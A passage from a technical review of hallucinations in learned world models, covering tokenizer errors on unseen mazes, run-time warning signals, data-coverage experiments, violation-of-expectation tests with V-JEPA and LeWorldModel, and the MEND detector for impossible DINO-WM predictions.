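| Hansen and Wang's, after fine-tuning | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Cosmos | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| DC-AE | 31.5 | 32.2 |

The off-the-shelf tokenizers did about equally well on both sets. Hansen and Wang created the unseen tasks for this dataset, so the older tokenizers can't have trained on them. A tokenizer can therefore accurately reproduce a maze it has never seen, if it has learned to encode a wide enough range of images.

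The variety of the training data is the most obvious explanation, but the tokenizers also differ in design and training. Hansen and Wang calculated their tokenizer's loss only on the hidden parts of each image. This trains it to complete a scene from familiar patterns, which may make it more likely to draw familiar walls. Training the same tokenizer on the same data without hiding anything would show how much the hiding contributes.

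Fine-tuning on 50 real trajectories per task largely repaired the reconstructions. Hansen and Wang collected these trajectories using several methods, and for some of these methods they compared updating only the transformer with updating both networks. In the table, rollout gain is the improvement in PSNR over repeating the last frame. The task score, from 0 to 1, comes from an agent that plans inside the model. Random actions scored 0.118.

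| Fine-tuning data | Networks updated | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Transformer | 17.2 | −11.3 | – |
| No actions | Both | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | Both | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | Both | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | Both | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Both | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
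| All combined | Both | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Updating only the transformer hardly helped. This is good evidence that the tokenizer was the main problem on the unseen tasks, because no transformer can predict the correct maze when the tokenizer has encoded a different one.

After fine-tuning on trajectories with no actions or random ones, the model drew much better pictures, but the planner scored lower on the tasks than before. Hansen and Wang point out that planning depends on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that lead to the goal, which such data may not cover. The planner may also have started its search from worse actions. It gets these from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and fine-tuning may have taught that policy to imitate an agent that does nothing. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

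### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang also propose three signals for detecting hallucinations while the model is running, none of which requires the true future or extra training.

The first is re-encoding error. The tokenizer decodes a predicted code $\hat z$ into a picture and then encodes that picture again:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

The error is large when the predicted code doesn't correspond to any picture the tokenizer can handle well. The second signal, flow instability, measures how much the transformer's estimate of the clean code keeps changing in the later denoising steps. The third signal is the variance among several predictions of the same next frame, each made from different random noise. Fast scenes raise all three signals even when the predictions are good, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in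 the scene.

They tested the signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy, so sequences with a higher signal tended to have worse rollouts. The next table compares the signals with simpler measures, again using AUC, where chance is 0.5.

| Measure | AUC for ignored actions | AUC for divergent rollouts |
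|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The motion figures suggest that part of the correlation comes from how Hansen and Wang constructed the measures. They define rollout accuracy relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame, which is hard to beat when almost nothing moves. They also divide the signals by motion, which makes the signals largest in the same still scenes. Scene motion alone identified divergent rollouts almost as well as the three signals did. A fairer test would compare sequences with equal motion, or use the rollout's absolute error.

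The second and third signals also can't distinguish what the model hasn't learned from chance. In the mug example, both signals would be high even though the network's estimates are the best possible, because the estimates keep changing until the last step and different noise puts the mug at different ends. Hansen and Wang describe the variance between seeds as epistemic uncertainty, but it includes aleatoric uncertainty too. Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem, but training several large models takes a lot of compute.

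Re-encoding error can miss a hallucination if the tokenizer replaces an unseen maze perfectly with a familiar one, because the familiar picture will produce nearly the same code again. In practice the replacement was evidently imperfect, since the motion-adjusted error averaged 3.9 on the unseen tasks, compared with 1.3 on the ten training tasks. For a real frame, comparing the frame with its own reconstruction is simpler and avoids this problem. Re-encoding error is more useful in imagination, where no real frame exists.

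The agent collected the "curiosity" data in the fine-tuning table by simulating several possible trajectories, picking the one with the highest re-encoding error and carrying it out in the real simulator. This method needed no expert or human data, and the resulting task score of 0.325 was about 90% of the score from either.

### Testing the data-coverage explanation

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come from too little training data for some situations and actions. On four tasks, re-encoding error was highest where the agent or object had rarely been. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang also continued training with every task sampled equally. Rollouts improved by 0.88 dB on average, the model responded more to actions, and all three warning signals fell. Reconstruction of unseen tasks did not improve,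 which fits the theory, since resampling can't add scenes that the data lack.

However, the number of training frames for a task barely predicted failure. This may only mean that frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a game with many levels takes far more frames to cover than a swinging pendulum.

An experiment with Dreamer 4 helps to separate coverage of scenes from coverage of actions. Minecraft has an ordinary world, the Overworld, and two other dimensions that look very different, the Nether and the End. A model trained only on the Overworld generated poor video from Nether scenes. Hafner and colleagues then trained a model on video from all three, but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, this model achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full set of action labels would have brought, depending on the measure. The model therefore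 needed to see the new scenes, but could apply much of what it had learned about the effects of actions in the Overworld to them.

Two other studies changed the loss or the representation while keeping the same data. Such changes should make little difference if coverage alone explains the results.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced the agents DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, STORM and Simulus. They froze each trained world model and ran it for up to 512 steps with a policy that had learned in the real game. In these rollouts, balls and paddles disappeared, a ball reversed direction for no reason, and one model failed to respond properly to actions. Rollouts with each agent's own policy had looked consistent. This fits the coverage explanation, since an outside policy can lead the model into situations that the original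 agent rarely met.

They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The third column below shows the results. The last two columns come from a separate experiment. In it, every world model trained on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with or without an extra loss for the ball.

| World model | Original agent | New policy, frozen model | Same data, no ball loss | Same data, ball loss |
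|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

All five new policies did far worse than the original agents. In the same test on all 26 Atari 100k games, the new policy scored lower in at least 22 games for each of the four models tested. One possible reason is that an agent in normal training keeps collecting real experience, which corrects the model wherever the policy begins to exploit its errors. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM gave inconsistent results. Each condition had only one training run, so the results only partly support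 the explanation.

The ball, like the key in the drawer, is too small to contribute much to the image loss. The extra loss averages the error over the ball's pixels alone. With the weight of 0.01 used for DIAMOND, a ball of two pixels in a frame of 4,096 would count about 21 times as much as before. With the extra loss and the same recorded data, four of the five models became better for training a policy. So a model can fail to learn a detail that the data covers well, because the detail has too little effect on the loss.

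The gains are probably smaller than they look. Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss in each model and chose the best one using the same scores they report. With the other two weights, DIAMOND scored −18.7 and −20.8, worse than with no ball loss. In Simulus, the ball loss applied only to the tokenizer. The policy's score rose, although the rollouts showed no clear improvement.

The choice of training data had effects at least as large. When Simulus trained on recordings from the STORM agent instead of the DIAMOND agent, its score without the ball loss rose from −16.8 to 1.0. The same switch lowered DIAMOND's score from −9.6 to −19.7. Because the same recordings helped one model and harmed another, coverage can't be judged from the data alone.

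The other study, *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can copy a fixed world, where the same start and the same actions always lead to the same images. It used two mazes and a Minecraft map. A model given the agent's true position and heading predicted the images with almost no error. The same architecture soon drifted when it worked from an ordinary encoder's latents.

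In a simulation of 10,000 frames, the second model kept generating views of same-coloured walls. Xia and colleagues think it was teleporting between places that looked alike. An encoder that learns only to reconstruct pictures may give two pink walls nearly the same latent, even if they are at opposite ends of the maze. The dynamics network can then move from one to the other in a single small step, which produces an unreachable state. The model's tendency to return to a few familiar views resembles the attractors in RSSM rollouts.

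To discourage this, they added two terms to the encoder's loss. One pulls together the latents of frames from the same short stretch of a trajectory, and the other pushes apart latents from different trajectories. This reduced the prediction error over 63 steps in all three environments and with all three dynamics networks. A small network could also read the agent's position and heading more accurately from the new latents. In the larger maze, its error fell from 0.106 to 0.058.

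These results suggest that poor representation can cause impossible jumps even when the model has trained on the map it has to copy. But the improved encoder also receives several recent frames, which by themselves help tell two pink walls apart. The model given the true position also has extra information, since one view of a wall doesn't reveal where the agent is. Xia and colleagues therefore show that better latents help, but not how much of the improvement comes from the way the latents are arranged and how much from the extra information.

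Together with the fine-tuning results, this makes data coverage a good explanation for the redrawn maze but only a partial one for errors that build up during a rollout. Data coverage also can't explain errors that occur because earlier frames have left the model's window. If the camera turns away from a mug for longer than the window lasts, the model has no record of where the mug was, no matter how much footage of mugs it trained on.

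## Feature-predicting world models shown impossible events

A joint-embedding model predicts the features that an encoder will compute from the next frame. It has no image loss, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the shine on a mug. Researchers often test these models by showing them an impossible event, such as an object jumping across a room, and checking whether the prediction error rises. The error usually rises after a large jump, but it also responds to colour and motion. Even when the error correctly marks an event as impossible, it doesn't show what state the model represents afterwards.

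### Predicting features without collapse

LeWorldModel has one of the simplest designs of this kind. Its encoder turns each frame into a latent $z_t$ of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next latent from recent latents and actions. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

A model trained on the first term alone can reach zero error if its encoder gives every frame the same 192 numbers and its predictor always outputs those numbers. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed model would also have zero error on surprising events, so every joint-embedding model needs a safeguard against it.

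LeWorldModel's safeguard is SIGReg, which projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder when the values along a direction don't follow a standard bell curve. Identical latents would form a single spike along every direction and get a large penalty. DINO-WM instead uses a frozen encoder already trained on other images. V-JEPA, a family of models that learn from video by predicting the features of hidden parts, takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of its own encoder.

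In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) use the agent's actions to guard against encoder collapse. During training, an extra network receives the latents before and after a transition and must identify the action that caused it from all the actions in the batch. If the encoder collapses, this network gets the same input every time and can only guess, so with 100 actions in the batch, its average loss can't fall below ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. In TwoRoom, where an agent goes through a door to a target in another room, this contrastive model succeeded in 90.7% of episodes, compared with 85.5% with SIGReg and 28.0% with no safeguard.

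A model can avoid collapse and still leave out important information. In PushT, the block-pushing task, Boylan and Hokamp used a linear probe to predict the block's angle from the latents. The probe explained 79% of the variance with SIGReg but only 51% with the contrastive safeguard. Before the pusher touches the block, the angle is almost unrelated to the action, so it does little to help the extra network. If the block turned by itself, the contrastive model's surprise might therefore be too low.

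Prediction error also has a problem that better training can't solve. The predictor outputs a single latent and minimises squared error, so it learns the average of the possible outcomes. If the mug is equally likely to end up at either end of the shelf, the error can therefore be smaller when the mug appears in the middle, where it never stands, than when it appears at either end. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) accept that their model can't sample several possible futures because using only one pass per predicted step makes planning faster.

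### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. If infants look longer at a ball that passes through a wall, they probably expected the wall to stop it. For a world model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, define the score for a matched pair of videos as

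$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where $E$ is the average error between predicted and actual features. A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gets half the pairs right.

Some videos are harder to predict than others, whether or not the events in them are possible, so the videos need to be matched. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) build each scene from four videos. For example, in two videos a ball rolls towards a brick obstacle and either changes course, which is possible, or passes straight through, which is impossible. The other two videos have no bricks, so rolling straight on is possible and changing course is impossible. A model that has a higher error whenever the ball changes course, with or without bricks, gets one pair right and the other wrong, and scores 50%.

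This score measures only whether the model registers the violation, not whether it correctly represents the state that follows. When a mug jumps across the room, a model may have a large error and then encode the new position correctly. If the encoder misses the jump and keeps the mug in its old place, the error will be small even though the encoded position is wrong.

### Teleported and recoloured objects

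*LeWorldModel* tests a world model on TwoRoom, PushT and Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Partway through a recorded trajectory, either objects jumped to random positions or one object changed colour. The jumps raised the model's error significantly in all three tasks. The colour changes raised it less, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

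Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, repeated the comparison with 100 matched events per task and found a much stronger response to colour. They also tested Fork-JEPA, their modified version of LeWorldModel. The table gives the average prediction error before and at the event.

| Task | Model | Normal | Recolour | Teleport | Teleport ÷ recolour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
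| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.0686 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.0072 | 0.43 | 3.20 | 7.5 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.0096 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| PushT | Fork-JEPA | 0.0086 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 3.4 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.0043 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 |
| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.0029 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

In TwoRoom, recolouring raised LeWorldModel's error to 23 times its normal level, compared with 30 times for teleportation. The two papers' tests differ in some details. In PushT, for example, Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal region instead of the block. Still, their results make it hard to argue that LeWorldModel barely responds to colour.

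An ordinary recording shows what happened after one action, but not what a different action would have done in the same situation. To train Fork-JEPA, Wu and colleagues therefore return the simulator to a recorded state, run both the recorded action and an alternative, and have the model predict the difference between the outcomes. A "lookback" loss also trains the model to recover the previous latent from the next one and the action.

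Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the possible effects of actions should also detect impossible ones. The results fit this, but they tested only the complete Fork-JEPA on impossible events, so the improvement might come from the lookback loss. In TwoRoom, that loss alone raised planning success from 86% to 100%, while the paired actions alone raised it only to 88%.

How the two models compare also depends on the baseline. Relative to the error from teleportation, recolouring affects Fork-JEPA much less than LeWorldModel. But in TwoRoom, recolouring raises Fork-JEPA's error to 59 times its normal level and LeWorldModel's to 23 times, because Fork-JEPA's normal error is so low.

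Boylan and Hokamp also use this second kind of ratio, but warn against comparing models by it. In one test they gave the model an action from a different clip, and in the other they replaced the real next frame with one from a different clip. The table gives the resulting error as a multiple of the model's normal error.

| Task | Safeguard | Swapped action | Swapped next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
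| PushT | SIGReg | 152 | 1,246 |
| PushT | Contrastive | 9.6 | 40 |
| Cube | SIGReg | 274 | 835 |
| Cube | Contrastive | 82 | 434 |

A model can get a huge ratio of swapped-frame error to normal error just by predicting ordinary frames very accurately. An error of 0.5, for example, is 500 times a normal error of 0.001 but only 50 times a normal error of 0.01. The SIGReg model therefore isn't necessarily 31 times better at detecting swapped frames in PushT. For each model, the swap raised the error in at least 99.95% of clips.

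That success rate is less impressive for swapped frames than for swapped actions. A predictor that always predicted no change would pass the frame test nearly every time, because the next frame usually looks more like the current one than like a frame from another clip. The same predictor would have a ratio of exactly 1 in the action test, because it ignores actions. The action test is therefore better evidence that these models have learned how actions affect the world.

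A world model's prediction error can depend on an object's colour. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) changed the block's colour in PushT without changing its position. In 233 of 256 episodes, LeWorldModel's error was higher when the block turned the same blue as the agent than when it turned a new shade of orange. This needn't be a fault, since colour helps to identify the objects in this task. Hristov and colleagues also point out that a sudden colour change can itself violate the expectation that objects keep their properties. Recolouring is therefore an imperfect control for a physical violation.

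### What the model represents after the jump

Wu and colleagues let the simulation continue from the object's new position, and the error fell as new frames entered the model's context. For example, if a model predicts each frame from the previous three and a cube teleports just before frame 6, frame 9 is the first frame it predicts using only frames from after the teleport.

1. The model predicts frame 6 from frames 3, 4 and 5. All three show the old position, so the error is high.
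2. It predicts frame 7 from frames 4, 5 and 6, and frame 8 from frames 5, 6 and 7. Both contexts contain the old and new positions, which is a brief memory-evidence conflict.
3. It predicts frame 9 from frames 6, 7 and 8, which all show the new position.

LeWorldModel predicts from three frames in PushT and Cube but from only one in TwoRoom, so its first prediction after the jump there depends only on the new position.

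LeWorldModel's encoder also processes each frame separately, so a frame of an agent that teleported to a spot gets the same latent as an identical frame of an agent that walked there. The latent isn't contradictory, because only the transition was impossible. In DreamerV3, the encoder receives the model's memory as well as the frame, so the agent's old position could influence how the encoder represents the new frame.

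The disadvantage is that LeWorldModel, like DIAMOND with its four-frame window, soon has no record of the jump. If a mug vanished, nothing in the context three frames later would indicate that the mug should still exist.

A falling error doesn't prove that the model represents the new state correctly, because the error would also fall if the encoder left the object out. On ordinary TwoRoom frames, a linear probe recovers the agent's position from the latent with a correlation of 0.996. Applying the same probe after a teleport would directly test whether the model represents the new position.

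The new state affects LeWorldModel's planning more than the surprise does, because the planner doesn't use the prediction error. In the paper's experiments, the agent carries out a whole plan of 25 time steps before planning again. If an object teleports after the third step, the agent still takes the other 22 actions, which it chose for the old position. It then encodes the current frame and makes a new plan from there. Adding a rule to replan when the prediction error is high could help the agent recover sooner.

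### Surprise in the wrong part of the picture

The usual score averages the error over the whole frame, so it doesn't show where the error came from. V-JEPA divides each frame into 196 patches. Suppose an impossible event covers four of them and raises their error by 0.07, while the error in the other 192 is 0.002 lower than in the possible video. The average difference is then about −0.0005, and the pair counts as wrong even though the error rose where it should have. A difference in the background can also make the score positive when the error didn't rise at the event.

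Xu and Cai measured how often this happens with V-JEPA models. They marked the patches where the object looks different in the possible and impossible videos, starting from the moment the videos diverge, and compared the score for those patches with the score for the whole frame. For one model, trained on videos from cameras worn by young children, the results for 150 pairs were:

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
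|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores gave different results on 43 pairs (28.7%). In the 19 pairs where only the global score was correct, the model seemed to detect the violation, but its error was no higher where the violation happened.

However, this was an early checkpoint that had learned little about these events. The global score was correct for 44% of pairs and the local score for 47%, both below chance. Agreement between the two scores was about 89% before training, fell to 59% early on and returned to 89% by the end, when accuracy was still close to 50%. High agreement therefore doesn't show understanding, since both scores can be wrong about the same pair.

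A released model trained on a similar collection of children's videos provides stronger evidence. In tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, its accuracy was about 80% with the global score but only 54% with the local one. A much larger V-JEPA model, trained on about two million videos, improved from 68% with the global score to 73% with the local one. The local score is also imperfect, because V-JEPA computes each patch's features from the whole clip, so some of the error caused by a real violation could appear in other patches.

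### A ball that falls through a platform

Even when the prediction error occurs in the right place, it may reflect an object's motion more than whether that motion is possible. Hristov and colleagues tested this in 256 simulated scenes. A ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stopped at that height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the features of the rest.

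| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

In both settings, error was higher on average when the ball stopped, so the violation score was positive over the opening and negative on the platform. This pattern would result if the model expected a falling ball to keep falling whatever was underneath. Testing only the opening would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support. Hristov and colleagues also set a single error threshold using separate scenes, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

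Another test replaced each short stretch of video with a single repeated frame. The frozen version usually had a higher error than the original, although nothing in it moved. Unlike in the earlier test, the encoder processed the whole stretch before the prediction, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that a high error can have causes unrelated to physical violations.

### Results on IntPhys 2

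V-JEPA can still do very well on simple scenes. Bordes and colleagues compared the original IntPhys benchmark, which has a similar four-video design, with the hardest part of IntPhys 2. That part has realistic objects, complex backgrounds and a moving camera.

| | Predicts | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2% | 56.4% |
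| Cosmos-4B | Compressed images | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Humans | – | – | 92.4% |

V-JEPA must have used the context in the original benchmark, because a model whose error depended only on motion couldn't score 98.3% on matched scenes. Almost all of that advantage disappeared in the harder scenes. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% (97 of 172 pairs), which random guessing would reach about one time in 20.

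These low scores reflect the models' short input windows as well as gaps in what they have learned about physics. IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than earlier benchmarks do, and the models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. Keeping a hidden object's last appearance inside the window can require skipping frames, which makes the motion less smooth.

These results are from 2025. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* still accepts new entries and keeps the answers to the held-out videos private. In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether a linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, could tell possible from impossible videos using V-JEPA 2's features. It was right 57.9% of the time on new scenes, compared with 49.2% using VideoMAEv2's features. V-JEPA 2's features therefore contain some information about whether an event is possible, though a linear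 classifier could extract little of it.

Further training has brought small gains on GRASP, another set of possible and impossible videos. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical time series to V-JEPA's training, raised accuracy on 2,048 pairs from 50.7% to 57.8%. Further training on video alone raised it to 55.6%, so more than two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the time series.

Models also still trail people on a newer test that combines sight and sound. Villar-Corrales and colleagues had models match each video or sound to its counterpart from the same physical event. In the scenarios without examples, their best encoder averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%, while people scored between 84% and 99%. The test doesn't measure surprise, but the results suggest that newer models still have difficulty with intuitive physics.

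### Models with no expected observation

MuZero predicts latent states, rewards, good actions and value (the total future reward it expects), but not the next observation. Its training never requires the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next frame, so the distance between the two isn't a meaningful measure of surprise. An unexpected reward can contradict MuZero's predictions, but a mug that vanishes without affecting the score may not contradict any of them.

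TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards and values and has no image decoder. Unlike MuZero, it is trained to predict the encoding of the next frame. Researchers can therefore measure its feature-prediction error as they do for LeWorldModel, although the reward and value losses also affect which features it learns.

For models like MuZero, Filos and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed a substitute for surprise. The model can estimate the value of the present state directly, or it can imagine $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards and then estimate the value of the state it reaches:

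$$\hat V_k = \hat r_1 + d\,\hat r_2 + \dots + d^{\,k-1}\hat r_k + d^{\,k}\,\hat V(s_k)$$

Here $d$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In a familiar state, training should make the estimates for different $k$ agree. They might be 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.007. In an unfamiliar state they might be 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Filos and colleagues used this spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, to guide exploration and to make agents more cautious in unfamiliar environments. This method needs only one model and one value function, so it takes less compute than training an ensemble.

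However, the spread of the value estimates measures how unfamiliar a state is for predicting reward, not whether it could have followed the previous state. If a model encodes only the current frame, a mug that teleports to a familiar shelf produces a familiar state, so the estimates may all agree.

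## Predicted states that could not occur

A world model can itself predict a state that the environment's rules don't allow. Such states are easy to look for in DINO-WM because each part of its latent state describes a particular patch of the image. Some of its predictions put the agent somewhere it could not have gone. An added detector can find many of the largest errors, but a planner may still select false predictions because they appear to reach the goal.

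### An agent inside a wall

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, to divide each frame into 14 rows of 14 patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of 384 numbers. The latent state is therefore a grid of 196 tokens, or 75,264 numbers. A transformer trained to minimise squared error predicts the grid for a later frame from recent grids and actions. A separate decoder can turn a grid into a picture for people to inspect, but planning doesn't use it.

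The predictor outputs a new token for every patch, and no part of the network checks whether a real frame could have produced the resulting grid of tokens. Suppose the agent is in one patch and the patch to its right is part of a wall. If the agent's features appear in the token to the right while the surrounding tokens still encode a wall, the decoder will draw an agent inside a wall. It could also draw two agents, or none. As in DreamerV3's mixed-up samples, each part may look ordinary even though the combination is impossible.

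### Reachable sets in a small maze

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines impossible predictions with two sets. $R(z)$ contains every state that can follow the current state $z$ under some action, and $R(z,a)$ contains only those that can follow under the agent's action $a$. A prediction outside $R(z,a)$ is a hallucination.

In the maze below, the agent is in cell 2. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way.

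```
+---+---+---+
| 1   2 | 3 |
+   +   +   +
| 4 | 5   6 |
+---+---+---+
```

From cell 2, the agent can move left to cell 1, move down to cell 5, or hit a wall and stay where it is, so $R(z) = \{1, 2, 5\}$. If it moves down, it can only reach cell 5, so $R(z,\text{down}) = \{5\}$.

| Action | Predicted position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Cell 5 | Correct |
| Down | Cell 1 | Incorrect action outcome |
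| Right | Cell 3 | Unreachable state |
| Right | Inside the wall between 2 and 3 | Unreachable state |

An incorrect action outcome is in $R(z)$ but not in $R(z,a)$. For example, the agent could have gone to cell 1, but not by moving down. An unreachable state is outside $R(z)$. "Unreachable" has a broader meaning here than usual because it also covers contradictory states, such as an agent inside a wall.

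Cell 3 is a valid state, and the agent can reach it in three moves through cells 5 and 6. Whether a predicted state is unreachable therefore depends on how much time the prediction covers. DINO-WM predicts five environment steps ahead in both tasks that Alrasheed and colleagues studied. If a prediction covered five moves in this small maze, the agent could reach any cell in that time, but it still could not be inside the wall.

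### A detector trained on real transitions

Nobody has a list of the reachable grids for a real task, so Alrasheed and colleagues trained a separate network, MEND, to estimate how far a predicted grid is from a valid one. Its training data are recorded transitions and include none of DINO-WM's predictions.

1. Take a real latent state $z_t$ and the real next state $z_{t+1}$.
2. Add random noise to the next state, giving $\tilde z = z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.
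3. Give the network $\tilde z$, $z_t$ and $\sigma$, and train it to output $-\varepsilon/\sigma$, which points from the corrupted state back towards the real one.

The network can't determine exactly which noise was added, so it learns the average direction from $\tilde z$ back to the next states that could have produced it. This vector, called the score, points in the direction in which the probability of a valid next state rises fastest.

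Suppose a state is a single number and 2 is the only valid next state. If the model predicts 2.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.39, the value used for detection, the score is $(2 - 2.5)/0.39^2 \approx -3.3$. Multiplying the score by $\sigma^2$ gives −0.5, the step from 2.5 back to 2.

MEND uses the squared length of the score to measure how suspicious the whole grid is, and the length of each token's part of the score to find which patches look wrong. It moves the grid towards a valid state by taking a small step along the score. MEND also needs some predictions known to be accurate to set a baseline for detection, because even accurate predictions look slightly unusual.

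The score may miss some invalid states. If 1 and 3 are equally likely next states, the pulls towards them cancel at 2, so the score is zero at their average, which is the prediction that squared-error training favours. Exact cancellation should be rare in a grid of 75,264 numbers, but a score near zero doesn't guarantee that a state is valid.

### How much the detector finds and corrects

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on Wall, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door, and PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze. Both environments are simple and deterministic. For comparison, they fitted a single Gaussian distribution to valid states and flagged predictions that were unlikely under it.

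| Measure | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC, MEND | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection AUC, single Gaussian | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Localisation AUPRC | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Change in error after one correction | −6.4% | −3.0% |
| Predictions improved by correction | 98.5% | 99.5% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the method ranks the wrong tokens above the others. Random ranking would score 0.50 here.

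The detection test's AUC of 0.80 measures how well MEND separates larger errors from smaller ones, which doesn't establish that it recognises impossible states. Alrasheed and colleagues couldn't observe the reachable sets directly, so they ranked the predictions by error and labelled the worse half as hallucinations. They argue that error is a good substitute in a deterministic environment, where only one next state is correct. But a prediction of cell 1 instead of cell 5 may be reachable despite its large error, and the error may be small when the predicted agent slightly overlaps a wall, which is impossible. A more direct test would be to read the agent's position from each predicted grid and check it against the simulator's walls.

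The localisation results are more convincing, because that test is meant to find token-level errors. The most suspicious fifth of the tokens, about 39 of the 196, contained roughly a third of the total error in single predictions and over 80% in long rollouts. This makes sense if the imagined agent has drifted to another part of the maze, since most of the background would still be right but the patches at its real and imagined positions would be wrong. In PointMaze, the total error more than doubled over a rollout, but localisation stayed about as accurate.

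Correction improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly. During a rollout, MEND had to correct every step because the effect of a single correction soon disappeared. On Wall, repeated correction reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step, 5.6% at the fifth and 3.5% at the ninth. Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test whether correction helps an agent complete tasks.

They explain the limit geometrically. Part of an error points away from the set of reachable states, and a step along the score can reduce it. The rest runs along the set, from the correct state towards another reachable one. For example, if the agent moves down from cell 2 to cell 5 but the model predicts cell 1, a step along the score should not move the prediction to cell 5, because both cells are reachable from cell 2.

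Chance can't cause this remaining error in a deterministic environment, although Alrasheed and colleagues call it aleatoric. The action determines the right answer, and MEND's main network doesn't receive the action. Adding the action as an input didn't help, with a detection AUC on Wall of 0.799 with it and 0.801 without it. They also tried an inverse-dynamics model, which estimates the action from two successive states, and flagged predictions whose estimated action differed from the real one. Its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. They attribute this to DINO-WM computing its prediction from the action, so that even a wrong prediction usually remains consistent with that action.

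### Plans that succeed only in the model

Predictions for recorded actions are an easier case than predictions that a planner has selected. DINO-WM plans with the cross-entropy method. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a version in which the planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted final states are closest to the goal. The planner then samples new sequences similar to those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

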